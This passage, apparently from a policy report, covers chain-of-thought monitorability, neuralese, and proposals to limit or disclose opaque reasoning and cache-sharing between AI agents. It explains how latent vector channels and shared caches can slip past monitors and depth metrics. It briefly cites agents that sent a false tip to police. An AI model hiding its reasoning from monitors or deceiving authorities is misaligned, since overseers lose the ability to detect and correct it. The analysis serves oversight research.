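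Several people have called for a joint commitment. Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, wants companies to adopt a common standard of avoiding neuralese. Tomek Korbak, the paper's first author, who now works at OpenAI, hopes that companies will commit never to train a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model. He doesn't consider Astra such a model, so his limit would allow a small amount of looping. Hashim reports that others object to any step that trades monitorability for performance, because the first such step breaks the norm.

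Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct takes the strict position for its own models. Mustafa Suleyman had argued for something similar in November 2025, when he told Semafor that people need to be able to control AI in language they understand (*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

### Written reasoning was never a full record

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks it is a mistake to make readable reasoning a principle. He considers the chain of thought too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety and wants work on making models understandable to go far beyond it. A colleague who writes as "roon" points out that every model already computes in vectors, and thinks developers need to preserve the ability to monitor a model, whatever the method. He predicted in September 2026 that within a year tools for reading a model's internal states would be at least as good as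 reading its chain of thought.

The evidence supports the first part of this argument. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, as it did in the medical diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. But an incomplete record is much better than none, and the alternatives are weak. In Denamganaï's tests, descriptions of activations gave a monitor far less information than the transcript did.

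Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that developers should not break a useful tool before a replacement exists just because it will eventually fail. Greenblatt doubts that strong replacements will arrive within a year. He also notes that they could overtake chain-of-thought monitoring only because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value, which would not be much of a success.

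A chain of thought is also evidence that people with no technical training can understand. They can read it and be alarmed by it, but they would have to trust the tool that produced a description of an activation before being alarmed by that description.

Achiam's argument supports investing in new tools, but it is a poor reason to give up text before those tools work. Researchers can develop them on small experimental models such as Coconut, which nobody depends on. Pachocki, who takes a middle view, hopes to restore some of the value of written reasoning and combine it with monitors that directly access a model's internal states.

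The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommends that the industry use architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought until other methods offer similar insight. The forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, qualifies this advice with "all else equal" and says that other considerations may override it.

### Limiting the design or the result

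A company that wants a firmer limit could restrict how it builds its models or set a standard for how well its monitors must work. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed a monitoring standard in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion from 2026. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers tried hard to bring out that ability. The monitor could use any tools the company uses in practice.

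This rule targets the actual danger. If reasoning that humans cannot read turns out to be harmless because good tools can read it, the company can use it. If a model fails, the company can improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the problem.

A reply in the same discussion argues for a simple commitment not to train such models. By the time a company can test a finished model, many people have worked hard on it and want to release it. They will dispute whether the test was fair, and starting again would be extremely expensive. Sabotage tests also cover only behaviour that testers thought to look for, while written reasoning can reveal problems nobody expected.

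Hubinger answers that colleagues are easier to persuade to drop a design once there is clear evidence against it. One objection is that the evidence may come too late, because a new architecture might change how fast unwritten reasoning improves while making little difference at first. Suppose the longest task an ordinary model can do without writing takes a person 10 minutes, and that this time grows by 30 percent with each generation, or by 50 percent with the new architecture. After one generation the figures are 13 and 15 minutes, a difference that a test could easily miss. After four they are 29 and 51 minutes, and by then the company may have built its tools, hardware plans and research around the new design.

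This is a strong argument for deciding early, but an early decision requires a definition that engineers can apply. One participant thought "neuralese" was too vague for binding rules. Another pointed out that an architecture with no limit on its serial depth has a precise mathematical description, so companies could at least ban such architectures. A company could also cap the depth of its models and still require them to pass a monitoring test.

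### Keeping a limit while rivals compete

Competition makes any voluntary limit hard to keep. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a month while both use readable designs. If one switches to vectors, it earns $12 million and its rival earns $7 million. If both switch, each earns $9 million, because neither has an advantage and both have more accidents. Each company earns more by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and earn less than when they started.

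The result changes if each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose the rival copies the switch as soon as it finds out. If it finds out after six months, the first company earns 6 × $12 million + 6 × $9 million = $126 million over the year, compared with $120 million if it had kept to text. If the rival finds out after one month, the first company earns only $111 million, less than if it had kept to text.

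Companies can also start the same race because of a false belief about a rival. Pachocki responded to the first report about Astra partly because he feared that rivals would mistakenly believe OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning and then do so themselves. Dean Ball, who works on AI policy, compared the dispute to arguing about a company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. He wants laws under which independent experts examine companies' architectures and report to the government and the public.

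Companies have some reason of their own to preserve monitoring, since they don't want to run a powerful system that can do serious damage undetected. But outsiders would bear part of the damage, so a company that considers only its own losses will give up too much monitoring.

### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) appeared on 10 September, nine days after the first report about Astra. It sets out what companies should disclose and how outsiders could check it.

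Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, and an independent evaluator would verify the figures. The evaluator would not need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees could be enough if they also had a way to report false figures to the evaluator. A company could express depth as a multiple of that of a published model, such as "three times as deep as Gemma 3 12B", if it measured both the same way. It could also report how much a new design improves what a model can do without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves the model overall.

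The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that no customer has used. They would not cover specialised image generators. Prototypes matter because a company can abandon an unmonitorable design more cheaply before scaling it up.

Companies would also share their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design greatly increases depth. In the example of the two companies, one that switched just after a review could gain from six months of secrecy, which an extra review could shorten.

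Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it thinks could damage monitorability, what evidence would convince it that one of them does not, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also indicate how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to those architectures.

The proposal sets no maximum depth, so a company could report a tenfold increase, explain its reasons and continue. Disclosure would still give rivals, customers and lawmakers more reliable information to respond to than an anonymous source and a post on X.

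### Why depth can miss shared caches

Redwood Research recognises that opaque serial depth does not fully measure communication between agents. Depth measures the length of a chain of computing steps, and sharing a cache can give an agent far more unreadable information without making that chain much longer.

Suppose agents A and B are both copies of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and A passes its cache to B. B's layer 21 can then read what A computed in its first 20 layers, and B continues through its own layers up to 36. The longest chain is therefore still 36 layers, the same as if B had worked alone. This is also true if 100 agents each send B a 500-token cache, which gives B more than 7 GB that nobody can read. By the formula that Sheffield and colleagues use, going from one of these caches to 100 raises the circuit depth only from about 2,700 steps to 2,900.

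Measuring depth would reveal the problem if A had reasoned in vectors first, because feeding back ten vectors before passing on the cache would make the chain about 11 times as long. So it works well for detecting long latent reasoning, including reasoning spread over several agents, but poorly for detecting a large exchange of vectors that takes few steps.

Redwood therefore wants companies to state separately whether their agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of each other's caches. The answers would need some detail, because a company that reuses a document's cache to save computation would answer yes to the last question even though anyone could still read the document. It would help if the company also said whether it keeps text from which an auditor could rebuild each cache.

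### The cost in trade secrets

Redwood acknowledges that this reporting would reveal some intellectual property, but considers the public interest strong enough to justify that. Achiam took a stricter view when commenting on the press reports about Astra. He argued that revealing technical methods helps advanced capabilities spread, so it should require an extraordinary public benefit.

Some disclosures help rivals more than others. Rivals learn little about how to build a model from reading that it is twice as deep as an older one. But if a leading company discloses that its agents share caches, rivals learn that the technique is worth trying, even without any details. Redwood would let companies redact what they publish while outside reviewers see everything relevant. This protects secrets, but the more a company redacts, the more the public has to rely on the reviewers' competence and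 independence.

### Monitorability as a condition of autonomy

Microsoft's policy report *AI Safety Can't Wait* (8 December 2026) links readability to how much autonomy agents should have. As Baronchelli summarises it, Microsoft argues that developers must be able to monitor advanced agents before giving them more autonomy in research and development. Microsoft also wants governments to set graduated limits on autonomous AI research, with stronger safeguards as agents become more capable and independent.

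Under such a rule, a team of agents whose work people can follow might run a series of experiments without human approval, while a team that exchanges caches would need approval for each one. A developer could still build the second team but would lose much of its speed advantage. This seems a sensible way to change the incentive, but it would not affect unreadable channels elsewhere, such as among agents that handle customers' payments.

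Several of Microsoft's other proposals would also help when agents communicate in vectors. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner and limited permissions, and controls outside the model would keep records that others can verify. An investigator could then find out which agent sent a cache and who was responsible for it, though the records would not reveal what the cache meant.

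Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, presents the report as a case for legislation. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as writing that the industry has created a system that nobody within it controls. His warning that agents are starting to communicate in neuralese is less well supported because, as Scribner noted, he did not name any systems that do so or say how widespread the practice is. Lawmakers could reasonably act before it spreads, but they would be relying on a prediction that it will.

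### Who answers for what an agent did

In *Suspicious Minds*, a November *Lawfare* article, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They say developers should not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinise. The article begins with incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

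That incident shows what an unreadable channel could hide. The police would have the tip however the agents had reasoned, but finding out whether the agents knew it was false or mistook the real world for a test could require a record of their reasoning. The answer affects what the developer needs to fix. The law also often treats a person who lies to the police differently from one who gives them false information by mistake.

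Accountability doesn't always depend on intent. A court may be able to hold a company responsible for careless testing without deciding what its agents believed. It would still help to know what warning signs the company had, but a company whose agents reason unreadably will have fewer of them on record. Lawmakers could remove any advantage this gives the company by requiring developers who choose unreadable channels to explain their agents' conduct, and by holding it against them if they can't.

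Readable reasoning also helps only if someone outside the company can see it when necessary. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users, and Pachocki writes that the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure. Giving investigators access after an incident, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face transcripts, preserves most of that protection.

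### Laws and commitments in December 2026

No law or official standard appears to prohibit or limit latent reasoning or latent messages. The closest is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Constantin writes that under the code, the reporting requested in the 2025 position paper becomes a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Filing information with a regulator does not itself limit latent reasoning or messages.

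In the system card for Astra, OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models' alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations. It did not specify the limit.

| Document | What it asks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Reporting on monitorability to the AI Office | Voluntary, and sets no limit |
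| Frontier Model Forum brief | A preference for designs that need written reasoning | Other considerations may override it |
| OpenAI's system card for Astra | No loss of monitoring beyond a limit | OpenAI has not named the limit |
| Microsoft AI's draft code | No neuralese in reasoning or between AI systems | Still a draft, for Microsoft's models only |

Pachocki goes further and calls for mandatory safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he expects slowdowns to become common. His essay does not propose a maximum depth or a rule on shared caches.

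Of the four documents in the table, only Microsoft's draft explicitly covers messages between AI systems. A developer that passed caches between copies of its own model today would probably not break any rule.
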